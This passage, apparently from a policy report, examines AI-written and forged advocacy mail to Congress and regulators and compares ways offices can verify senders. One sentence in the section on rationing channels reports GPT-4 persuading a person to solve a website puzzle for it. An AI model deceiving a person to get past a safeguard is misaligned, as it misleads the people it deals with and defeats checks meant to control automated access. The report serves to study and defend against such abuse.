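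Several of the emails, sent under different names, had the same CiviClick address. Another thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff then contacted 172 of the people named as senders to ask whether they had written. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it.

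The district correctly concluded that it could not judge the whole batch from these answers. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, three in five would be consistent with a false share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably were not, because people who never wrote may be more likely to reply, out of alarm, or less likely, because they delete the enquiry as spam. On the most cautious assumption, that all 167 people who did not reply had written, three false letters in 172 would still suggest about 350 in 20,000, if staff picked the names at random. Bob Wise's staff learned far more from 15 people in 1995 because they found out about every one.

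GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times investigation, claims in its headline that AI generated the comments and that they swayed the decision, but neither is certain. Clevinger later denied that CiviClick had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He has an obvious interest in denying it, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, doubts him, but nobody has published proof that AI wrote the emails.

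The effect on the vote is uncertain too. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink said almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, and the federal prosecutor for the area had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and many opponents worried about the cost. Still, a single changed vote would have produced a tie, so the emails could have mattered even if they persuaded only a few members. Environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Neither had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote.

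Officials elsewhere have had similar experiences. In North Carolina, CiviClick helped to produce emails supporting a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied, the people named as senders said they had not sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on emails opposing air-quality rules said they had never sent them. Speak4, the firm behind that campaign, also advertises its use of AI. Ordinary correspondence was enough to uncover the denials in both places, but it is unclear whether AI wrote the emails.

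By June 2026, Bloomberg was reporting that energy projects and environmental rules were drawing large volumes of comments, often produced with automation and AI. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes the report, which added that some agencies were considering systems to screen out comments that AI might have written. Such a system could reject honest comments from people who used a chatbot, while still letting through forgeries typed by hand.

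### What has reached Congress

There is less evidence from Congress. In December 2025 Ken Ward, who runs digital services for the House, told a subcommittee of the Committee on House Administration that people and advocacy groups were "already leveraging AI to reach and influence Congress". Ward had founded Fireside, a company that sells correspondence systems, so he was in a good position to know, but he gave no figures.

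AI has caused more visible trouble in the House Office of Legislative Counsel, which turns members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-generated bills full of errors were swamping the office, according to Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Congressional staff and outside advocacy groups were both using chatbots to write them (Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026)). As with mail, the burden falls on the recipients. Drafts take minutes to produce, and the office's professionals have to find the mistakes.

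### AI in the House mailroom

Congressional staff now have AI tools too. By the December 2025 hearing, 150 members' offices had licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and licences were due to become available to every House office in January 2026. Copilot is a general tool for writing and summarising, but companies were also developing software specifically for constituents' mail. At an event in September 2025, more than 20 presenters showed the House new tools, some of which used AI to sort messages automatically or identify the sender's opinion.

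A tool that compares messages by meaning could correctly count form messages that senders have altered, such as the liquor-tax coupons Senator Bentsen received in 1986. It could also group emails that make the same request in different words, which software can't do reliably by looking for shared text. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, advised the House to use AI for sorting and organising, not for making decisions, because language models sometimes produce false information.

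Most of these tools can't yet access the mail. Each member's correspondence is stored in one approved supplier's system, which other companies can't access. Ward proposed that the House hold a separate store of data for each member, which he called a data lake. A member could then use one company's program to sort messages and another's to draft replies, with both working from the same records, without replacing the existing correspondence system. Ward said that building the store would take several years.

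Representative Norma Torres of California worried about the private information in casework. She wanted anyone who answered the phone, including an intern, to be able to tell callers how their case was going without seeing their Social Security numbers. Ward replied that the store could have different access rules for different kinds of data, and that the House did not propose to put all of it into a language model.

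He also described how, with the store, a member could receive an invitation to co-sponsor a bill along with figures on which constituents had written for and against it. That would be a real improvement on most mail reports, but it would also give the tally more weight when the member decides. If software had generated a third of the messages, the member would see a precise number with no sign that it was unreliable.

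Noveck offered Brazil as an example of AI sorting that already works. Brazil's Senate has let the public submit questions for committee hearings by phone or online since long before generative AI. AI tools now help its staff remove duplicates, group similar questions and highlight those most relevant to the committee's work. The Senate received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023, an average of 84 per hearing, and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, an average of 157. According to the staff, senators call to ask for their list if it is late. No committee's staff could easily read and combine 157 questions by hand before every hearing, though the increase doesn't show that AI attracted more people.

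Grouping messages this way works better for questions than for opinions. A good question about a dam is useful to a senator even if a chatbot wrote it. But the size of a group may not show how many people care about the topic, since anyone could make it look popular by submitting the same question many times in different words.

### AI-drafted replies

Some offices will also want AI to write back. Liye Fu and three colleagues, one of them Kreps, tested this by asking 120 people to play the part of legislative staff and answer three emails each. The emails were real open letters sent through Resistbot, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. One group of 40 wrote unaided. A second could ask GPT-3 for single sentences, and a third could ask it for a complete draft. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated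 Communication*, report how long each group took and how the replies fared with 1,000 other people, who rated them from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful):

| How the reply was written | Minutes for three emails | Rating | Rating when readers knew AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, unaided | 16.4 | 0.57 | n/a |
| With suggested sentences | 15.8 | 0.60 | not given |
| By editing a complete draft | 8.5 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
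| By GPT-3 alone | n/a | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Generic automatic reply from a legislator | n/a | 0.24 | n/a |

Complete drafts nearly halved the time people took to reply and produced the best-rated replies. Suggested sentences saved almost no time, because people spent the time saved on choosing among them. When people received a complete draft, GPT-3 wrote on average three-quarters of the words in their final replies. They sent 26% of the drafts unchanged and discarded only two of 120. In a real office, sending an unedited draft could commit the member to a position he or she doesn't hold.

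The participants were volunteers from an online panel who listed politics as a hobby, and their task was simpler than a legislative correspondent's. They had no letter library to draw on, so the time saved applies mainly to letters that need a new reply, which used to wait longest. Saving three minutes on a draft matters little if the draft then waits a week for senior aides to approve it. Raters judged only whether a reply was helpful and reasonable, and could not check whether it was true.

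Kreps and Maurice Jakesch ran two experiments on how constituents react to canned, AI-assisted and fully AI-written replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises the results as showing that AI increases trust by making replies more personal and responsive.

That seems to conflict with a survey that Michael Neblo presented at the December 2025 hearing. In it, 80% of respondents said that AI chatbots were not acceptable for matters of substance, and chatbots came last among the ways of communicating with Congress. But Neblo's respondents were judging chatbots in general, while the people in the experiments were judging a finished letter, sometimes one that a person had edited. Fu and colleagues found a similar split among participants who had used complete drafts. They were keen to use such a tool for their own email, but less comfortable with their legislators using it on them.

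Telling readers about the AI lowered the ratings by only 0.04 to 0.06, which could be due to chance, and even the lower ratings were more than twice the generic reply's. People may dislike the idea of an AI-written answer and still prefer it to the stock letter that many offices send now. Neblo thought AI suitable for routine work such as booking tours of the Capitol and tallying opinions, but warned that it would "not dent the core problem" unless offices spent the time they saved listening to constituents.

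## Which old methods work against AI-written mail

A chatbot can now write almost any letter that a constituent could, so staff can infer much less about a sender from a letter's wording than they used to. They can still learn from facts outside the wording, such as the company that delivered the message, the address on it and whether the person named on it remembers sending it. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) separates a message's content from its context, meaning the who, why, where, when and how of an exchange. A telegram, for instance, carried a stamp with the originating office and the date. Congressional offices have used both kinds of evidence since the 1930s, and AI has damaged the methods that depend on wording far more than those that depend on context.

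### Matching identical text

Staff could tell from repeated wording that one organiser was behind many letters. Most of the fake net neutrality comments of 2017 were also easy to spot this way, because the forgers kept submitting the same text with a few words changed, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020). Michael Weiss, then a student at Harvard, warned in a paper that programs could already write comments that were nearly impossible to tell from a person's.

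A campaign can now use AI to word each of 5,000 supporters' letters differently, and software that looks for shared text will treat each one as an individual letter. Text matching still catches the form messages that many organisers openly use, but staff can no longer assume that an unmatched message came from somebody writing alone.

Software that groups messages by meaning could repair part of this damage, but offices may not be allowed to use it on constituent mail. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in the summer of 2025. A year later an aide told the Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that "you're still not supposed to put constituent data into AI", but admitted not knowing all the rules. Beth Noveck told the December 2025 hearing that AI can filter out private details such as Social Security numbers, though she was talking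 about public comments to committees, which contain far less private information than casework does.

Grouping by meaning also disadvantages people who write on their own. If a nurse's email about her hospital asks for much the same thing as 900 messages from a hospital association, the software groups them together. The old method would have separated her email because of its unusual wording.

### Personal detail as proof of effort

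Staff valued individualised messages partly because writing one took time. ModernAction, an advocacy website, now builds a message to Congress in three steps. It recommends, but doesn't require, that users add a point of their own, and offers an example: "My daughter's school closed twice last fall because of wildfire smoke." The site tells users that 92% of staff say individualised messages influence undecided lawmakers, compared with 56% for form messages. Staff gave those answers when writing an individualised message usually took some work.

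A personal letter is weaker evidence that the sender cares about a bill when it takes less work to send. In the earlier example of a costly signal, 1,000 of a district's 100,000 people cared enough about a bill for it to affect their vote, and they sent about 83% of the letters. Now suppose that a personal letter takes one click, the same effort as a form message, and that people send them at the rates the example used for form messages: 20% of those who care and 2% of everyone else. Only about 9% of the letters would then come from people who care.

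| | Letters that take effort | One-click personal letters | The same letters grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people who care | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| From everyone else | 10 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| What staff see | 60 different letters | 2,180 different letters | One group of 2,180 |
| Chance that a sender cares | 83% | 9% | 9% |

As before, the result depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of writing, which falls from 500 to 10 when sending a letter takes one click. The calculation does not include the letter's quality, so a more moving letter is no better as evidence if everybody can get one with a click.

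Grouping messages by meaning lets staff see that 2,180 people have asked for the same thing, as they could when they batched form messages. Staff still can't tell which 200 of those people care, and the letters that a few people spent an evening writing look like the rest.

Personal detail is still useful as information. If a school closed twice because of smoke, a member can mention it in a hearing whether the parent or a chatbot wrote the sentence. But a chatbot can also invent the closures, so staff should call the school before the member repeats the claim. Checking a fact takes a few minutes, and few letters contain one that a member would want to use. Judging letters by their facts is also fairer to people who find writing hard, because they get credit for what they know.

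### Residency checks

An address in the district never proved that the person living there wrote the message, and AI hasn't changed that. One contractor in the net neutrality campaign promised to find supporters through online advertisements but instead used names and addresses stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*.

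AI makes a list of constituents' addresses more useful to a forger, since a language model can use each address to pick a local hospital or factory to mention. Residency checks are still worth keeping because they remove outsiders and badly invented senders with little effort, but passing one doesn't show that the named person agreed to the message. The checks also turn away some real constituents, such as people who have no fixed address or are afraid to give one to a politician.

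The email addresses a forger uses can help reveal the fraud. The journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine obtained the comments that organisations had uploaded in bulk to the Federal Communications Commission and checked large samples of the email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a website that reports whether an address has appeared in a known data breach. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses belonged to victims of the same breach, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A genuine campaign would not draw almost all its supporters from the victims of one breach.

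This test doesn't depend on the text, so AI rewriting can't defeat it. It works only on large batches, because millions of honest people have also had their data stolen. A forger could avoid it by taking names from a voter file or mixing several lists. The House could run it better than a member's office, because it could compare a campaign's addresses across all 435 districts.

### Identifying the sending organisation

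Staff have long wanted to know who organised a campaign, and the Communicating with Congress interface gives them the vendor and campaign numbers with each message. Those numbers stay the same however much AI varies the wording. But an organiser can avoid them by having supporters send AI-written emails from their own accounts, or by having a program fill in each member's web form.

A firm's identity matters because the same firms work on many campaigns. Three of the lead generators in the net neutrality case had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns and had committed fraud in nearly all of them, according to the New York attorney general's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2021). Those campaigns produced more than a million fake comments to other agencies and more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. Anyone who caught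 one of these firms had good reason to doubt its later campaigns, even if the letters sounded natural.

But the firm that recruits supporters may not be the one that delivers their messages. Some of the net neutrality contractors passed the work to others, including one that did not run the promised kind of sign-up website. A vendor number identifies only the last company in the chain. Some reformers want a federal law that makes companies and interest groups disclose what they spend on campaigns like these. The sociologist Edward Walker, who studies the firms that run them, doubted that penalties like those in New York would stop astroturfing on their own.

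Identifying the organiser is still one of the most useful low-effort methods. The main danger is still that staff will use it to dismiss a whole campaign. A small group without a vendor may also look more suspicious than a well-funded one.

### Tallies and stock replies

When staff tally messages, they assume that each one represents a different person. Offices used to catch repeat senders partly by noticing the same letter twice, but a supporter can now use software to send a different letter every week. Staff can still count names and addresses instead of messages, which catches repeat senders but not people using stolen names.

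The larger problem is how to describe the total. Many offices separate form messages from individual letters, and organised mail written with AI now gets counted in the second group. In written testimony, Neblo warned that careless use of AI tools could distort representation by favouring "the loudest or most automated voices". A mail report could reduce that risk if it listed messages by how they arrived, for example 900 through the hospital association's vendor and 300 through the web form with no known organiser. The office knows how the messages arrived, but it can now only guess how many are individual letters.

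Stock replies cost so little that offices can keep sending them despite AI-written mail, and they can also help identify messages sent in someone else's name. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* that agencies let people report comments falsely filed in their names and ask for their removal. A congressional office could similarly add a line to its stock reply asking recipients to get in touch if they did not send the original message.

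A line in the office's reply asking people to say if they didn't send the message would bring in denials but no confirmations, so the office couldn't work out how common forgery was. A forger may also have given his own email address with a real person's name, and the reply would then never reach that person. Denials are therefore a reason to start a proper check.

### Asking the people named on the letters

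In 1935 Hugo Black's committee searched the telegraph companies' files to find out who had paid for the telegrams. Today's equivalent is the logs of advocacy platforms, which may show when a supporter clicked, from which internet address, and what they agreed to. California legislators asked the state attorney general in March 2026 to investigate the emails about gas heaters, according to CleanTechnica (2026). One of them, Senator Ben Allen, said Californians "deserve to know who was behind it". A legislator's office can't demand such logs as prosecutors can, so it has to ask the senders.

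Asking people whether they sent a message works because they generally know whether they wrote to a politician, and AI does not change that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, tried this with public comments to ten federal agencies. It took random samples of comments from 2013 to 2017 and emailed more than 10,000 people, according to Reg Report's *Did you say that?* (2019). The survey had only two questions.

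GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports that, depending on the agency, between 5% and 30% of people surveyed said they had not made the comment submitted under their name, and between 48% and 87% confirmed that they had. At the agency with the fewest confirmations, at least 22% did neither. The margins of error were as wide as nine points. The survey could not cover comments without an email address, which were the majority at eight of the ten agencies. Even so, false attribution was common at some agencies well before chatbots.

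An office needs fairly few answers to estimate the share of senders who did not consent. If it picks names at random, the number of answers is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²,

where *p* is the true share and *E* is the margin of error at 95% confidence. The office doesn't know *p*, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. It then needs about 96 answers for a margin of ten points, 384 for five points and 1,067 for three. These numbers are almost the same for a campaign of 5,000 messages as for one of 500,000. To find out merely whether something is wrong, 29 answers are enough. If one sender in ten did not consent, the chance of hearing at least one denial is 95%.

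These calculations assume that everyone answers. Suppose an office picks 100 names from a campaign of 5,000 and 40 people reply, 30 confirming that they wrote and 10 denying it. The denial rate among those who replied is 25%, but the share of the whole sample who didn't write could be anywhere from 10%, if all 60 silent people wrote, to 70%, if none of them did.

If a share *r* of the sample answers and a share *d* of those people deny writing, the share of the whole sample who did not write lies between *rd* and *rd* + 1 − *r*. The width of that range is 1 − *r*, so only a higher response rate can narrow it. Contacting 1,000 people at the same response rate would cut the ordinary margin of error from about 13 points to four, but the range would still be 60 points wide. In the gas heater case, five of 172 people answered, so the share could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

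The office should therefore spend its time on the people who did not answer. It could pick 20 of the 60 at random and keep phoning, writing or visiting until it had reached them all. If eight of the 20 denied writing, it would assume the same rate among all 60, or 24 people. Adding the ten earlier denials gives 34 of 100, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. At half an hour per person, the extra work would take ten hours.

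If a forger supplied the phone number or email address, an AI program can now reply "yes, I wrote that" when staff check. Staff should find the contact details themselves, for example in the voter file or from earlier casework. For impersonation with AI-generated voices, the FBI (2025) similarly advises looking into the number and verifying the person's identity independently.

Calling people to check that they wrote can also embarrass those who did. A call about a letter on abortion could reveal the letter to whoever answers the phone, so staff should speak only to the person named and say that they are calling people chosen at random. With those precautions, contacting a random sample is the strongest of the old methods, and an office needs it only for campaigns large enough to affect a decision.

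The website *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lists the people named on comments about the gas heater rules, so that anyone can search for their own name. It can do this because comments to the district are public, while letters to a member of Congress are not. The site reaches only people who think to look.

### Closing or rationing a channel

Offices have at various times shut down email addresses, switched off fax machines and added puzzles to web forms. These measures relied on people who hardly cared being unwilling to take the time needed to reach an office. Software can now do the work for them, and a sum like those used in 2006 would not stop it. *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis* (Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2023) reports that programs tend to solve website puzzles faster than people do. It also cites a test in which the model GPT-4 persuaded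 a person to solve a puzzle on its behalf.

Requiring an extra step to send a message now has the opposite of the effect offices intend. The additional minutes discourage constituents who write on their own but don't slow a program, so the amount of automated mail stays the same. Noveck told the Committee on House Administration that Congress receives more than 81 million phone calls a year. That is about 600 per member every working day. Closing one channel would lead more people to call, including people who need help with a passport or a pension.

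One form of rationing that still works is counting only one message per person on each bill. Constituents lose nothing by this if the office keeps reading everything they send. But it doesn't stop someone with a list of real names from sending a message under each one.

### Known local people and meetings

Forgers have long exploited legislators' trust in people they know, as with the 2009 letters sent in the name of the local NAACP branch. A familiar voice on the phone used to be enough to confirm who was calling, but AI can now clone voices. Members of both chambers have already experienced this kind of impersonation, according to Keeping Pace, a newsletter for congressional staff. It recommends agreeing a code word in advance, or hanging up and calling back. Calling back works just as well for checking a letter from a hospital director or a union branch.

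Attending a meeting in person is still evidence that someone cares about an issue, because it takes effort and a chatbot can't do it for them. Suppose the office in the example invites all 2,180 one-click senders to a meeting in the district. If 10% of the 200 who care come, and 0.5% of the other 1,980, then 20 people who care and about ten who don't will attend. About 67% of the people in the room will care, compared with 9% of all the senders.

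The drawback is that, in the same example, 180 of the 200 stay at home. Some work nights or look after children, and others live hours from the district office. An office that listened only to people it met would hear mainly from those with spare time and from groups that can afford to train and send people.

Meetings also cost more now. Representative Norma Torres said at the hearing that town halls need police and other security to protect attendees as well as the member. She described holding events for about 120 people, or round tables of 30 or 40, instead of town halls that could draw 400 to 600. Representative Mike Carey mentioned death threats against members.

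### Verified identity

Offices could ask senders to prove who they are. Countable, which sells advocacy software, recommends that people register and authenticate themselves before sending a message. The air quality district in Los Angeles is considering a secure portal for comments, as Takemura reported. The proof itself could come from several places, and Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues compare four of them:

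| Who vouches for the sender | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Estonia's digital identity, which also covers voting and taxes | The state controls the system and could misuse it |
| The sender's body | Worldcoin, which scans irises | Nobody can replace a stolen iris scan, and some people can't use the scanners |
| A large company | Signing in with a Google account | The proof is only as good as the company's own checks |
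| Other people | Networks in which members vouch for one another | One person can create many accounts that vouch for each other |

Strong identity checks would largely end the use of stolen names, which no other method here can prevent. But they would also attach a verified identity to every political opinion a constituent sends. Jain and colleagues expect governments to choose centralised systems and worry that these could endanger democracy.

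A check would also shut some people out. Torres said that nearly one in three working Americans has very little digital skill. She recalled that when the Department of Veterans Affairs began to require digital IDs, her office had to help constituents get physical cards. These people are often already the least likely to write to Congress.

A verified name also does not show that the person cares. If all 2,180 people in the example proved who they were, still only 200 of them would care. A real person can also lend a name in return for a gift card, as the lead generators of 2017 had promised to arrange. Identity checks make most sense for casework, where an office needs to know whose records it is discussing. For opinions, a random check of senders gives most of the protection and requires nothing from those the office does not pick.

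### AI-text detectors

Some agencies are considering systems that screen out comments AI may have written. One argument against such systems is that they could also flag Congress's own documents. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through a detector made by the company Pangram, which flagged 25% of the documents that members had submitted in the latest three months. Those documents came from real offices that meant what they submitted. An office that rejected constituents' letters because a detector flagged them would apply a stricter rule to the public than to itself.

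Decker considers Pangram exceptionally accurate and says the company tries hard to avoid flagging human writing. Even so, if an office received 20,000 messages a year from constituents who wrote without AI, a detector with a 1% error rate would wrongly flag 200 of them.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not tell an office which messages are forged. Suppose an office receives 1,000 messages, of which constituents wrote 400 with a chatbot's help and forgers generated 50. The detector flags all 450, but 89% of those come from real constituents. Many of them may have used a chatbot because English is not their first language or because they have trouble writing.

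In 2021 Free Press, a group that had campaigned for net neutrality, responded to a draft of the Administrative Conference's recommendation by warning federal agencies against treating mass comments from the public like fraudulent ones. The same objection applies to detectors. Staff could reasonably use a detector to help decide which campaign to sample first, but they should never use one to decide whether a constituent gets an answer.

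### Opinion polls

In a poll of a random sample, the office chooses whom to ask, so a campaign that sends another 10,000 letters has no effect on the result. About 400 answers would be enough to estimate district opinion to within five points, and would have corrected many of the wrong guesses that congressional staff made in the 2016 survey. ModernAction urges people to write by citing an experiment that appears to be Butler and Nickerson's in New Mexico, but the legislators in that experiment received poll results, not letters.

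Polls also have weaknesses. An online poll that anyone can join is as easy to flood as an inbox, so the sample has to be random, which costs more. Non-response widens the uncertainty here too. Polls are also poor at finding people who care a great deal. In the example, only 1% of the district does, so a sample of 400 would include about four of them, and most of the other respondents may never have heard of the bill. Polls can replace the tally well on prominent issues, but they are a poor substitute for letters, which can alert a member to a problem that no pollster has thought to ask about.

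### Invited town halls

Michael Neblo's institute at Ohio State University has spent 19 years testing deliberative town halls, in which constituents question their member and discuss an issue online. Organisers individually invite a random sample of the constituency. They survey people beforehand, hold a moderated forum, and survey everyone again about two weeks later, including a control group that did not attend. Each guest gets a verified link. Neblo conceded that a guest could pass it to somebody else, but said the two could not use it at the same time.

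According to Neblo, 94% of participants called the forums very valuable for democracy and would do another. Previously disengaged people contributed more than those who already call their member's office. In the first round, participants submitted more than 1,400 questions, and moderators removed none as abusive. The format has worked with more than 7,000 people. Two weeks after a national forum with Representatives Derek Kilmer and William Timmons, participants' hostility towards the other party had fallen by the equivalent of 38 years of its growth.

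The 94% figure comes only from people who accepted an invitation and attended, and those who disliked the idea presumably stayed away. More than 70% of respondents to Neblo's 2025 survey said they were willing to engage with members, but he noted that people exaggerate how willing they are to take part in politics. He also designs these forums, so he has an interest in their success.

The forums also measure something different from a poll or a tally. Participants hear the member's case before the second survey, so the opinions they hold afterwards are not those of the district at large. Neblo said that no member had lost trust or approval by taking part, which makes the forums attractive to politicians. A member who wanted to learn from the forums would also need to look at the first survey and the questions people asked.

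A lack of staff time is the main obstacle to holding these forums. Neblo testified that members and staff who took part found them valuable, but that offices "simply lack the time and resources" to hold them regularly. In his trials, the institute handled the sampling and the surveys. He wanted AI to serve as "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". An office could use the hours AI saves on drafting replies to run one forum a year, on a bill where it distrusts the mail.

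### The methods compared

| Method | What it relies on | Does AI remove it? | Cost to honest constituents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching identical text | One organiser uses one text | Yes, though grouping by meaning restores the count | Individual letters end up among campaign mail |
| Personal detail | Writing takes effort | Yes, but true details are still useful | People who write by hand get no credit for it |
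| Residency check | The address is in the district | No, but it never showed consent | Excludes people without a fixed address |
| Identifying the organiser | A known firm delivers the mail | Only if the campaign avoids the interface | Staff may dismiss everyone in a campaign |
| Tally | One message means one person | Partly, so count people and list the route | Small |
| Stock reply | The person named receives it | No, unless the forger supplied the address | Small |
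| Sampling senders | People remember whether they wrote | No, if staff find the contact details | An occasional awkward call |
| Rationing a channel | Getting through takes time | Yes | High, including for casework |
| Known people and meetings | Staff recognise or meet the person | On the phone, yes, but not in person | Favours people with time and connections |
| Verified identity | A trusted body vouches for the sender | No, but it doesn't show that the sender cares | Loss of privacy, and exclusion |
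| AI-text detector | Honest people write without AI | Yes | False accusations |
| Opinion poll | The office chooses whom to ask | No, if the sample is random | Small, but misses rare and urgent problems |
| Invited town hall | The office invites a random sample | No | Small, but few offices have the staff |
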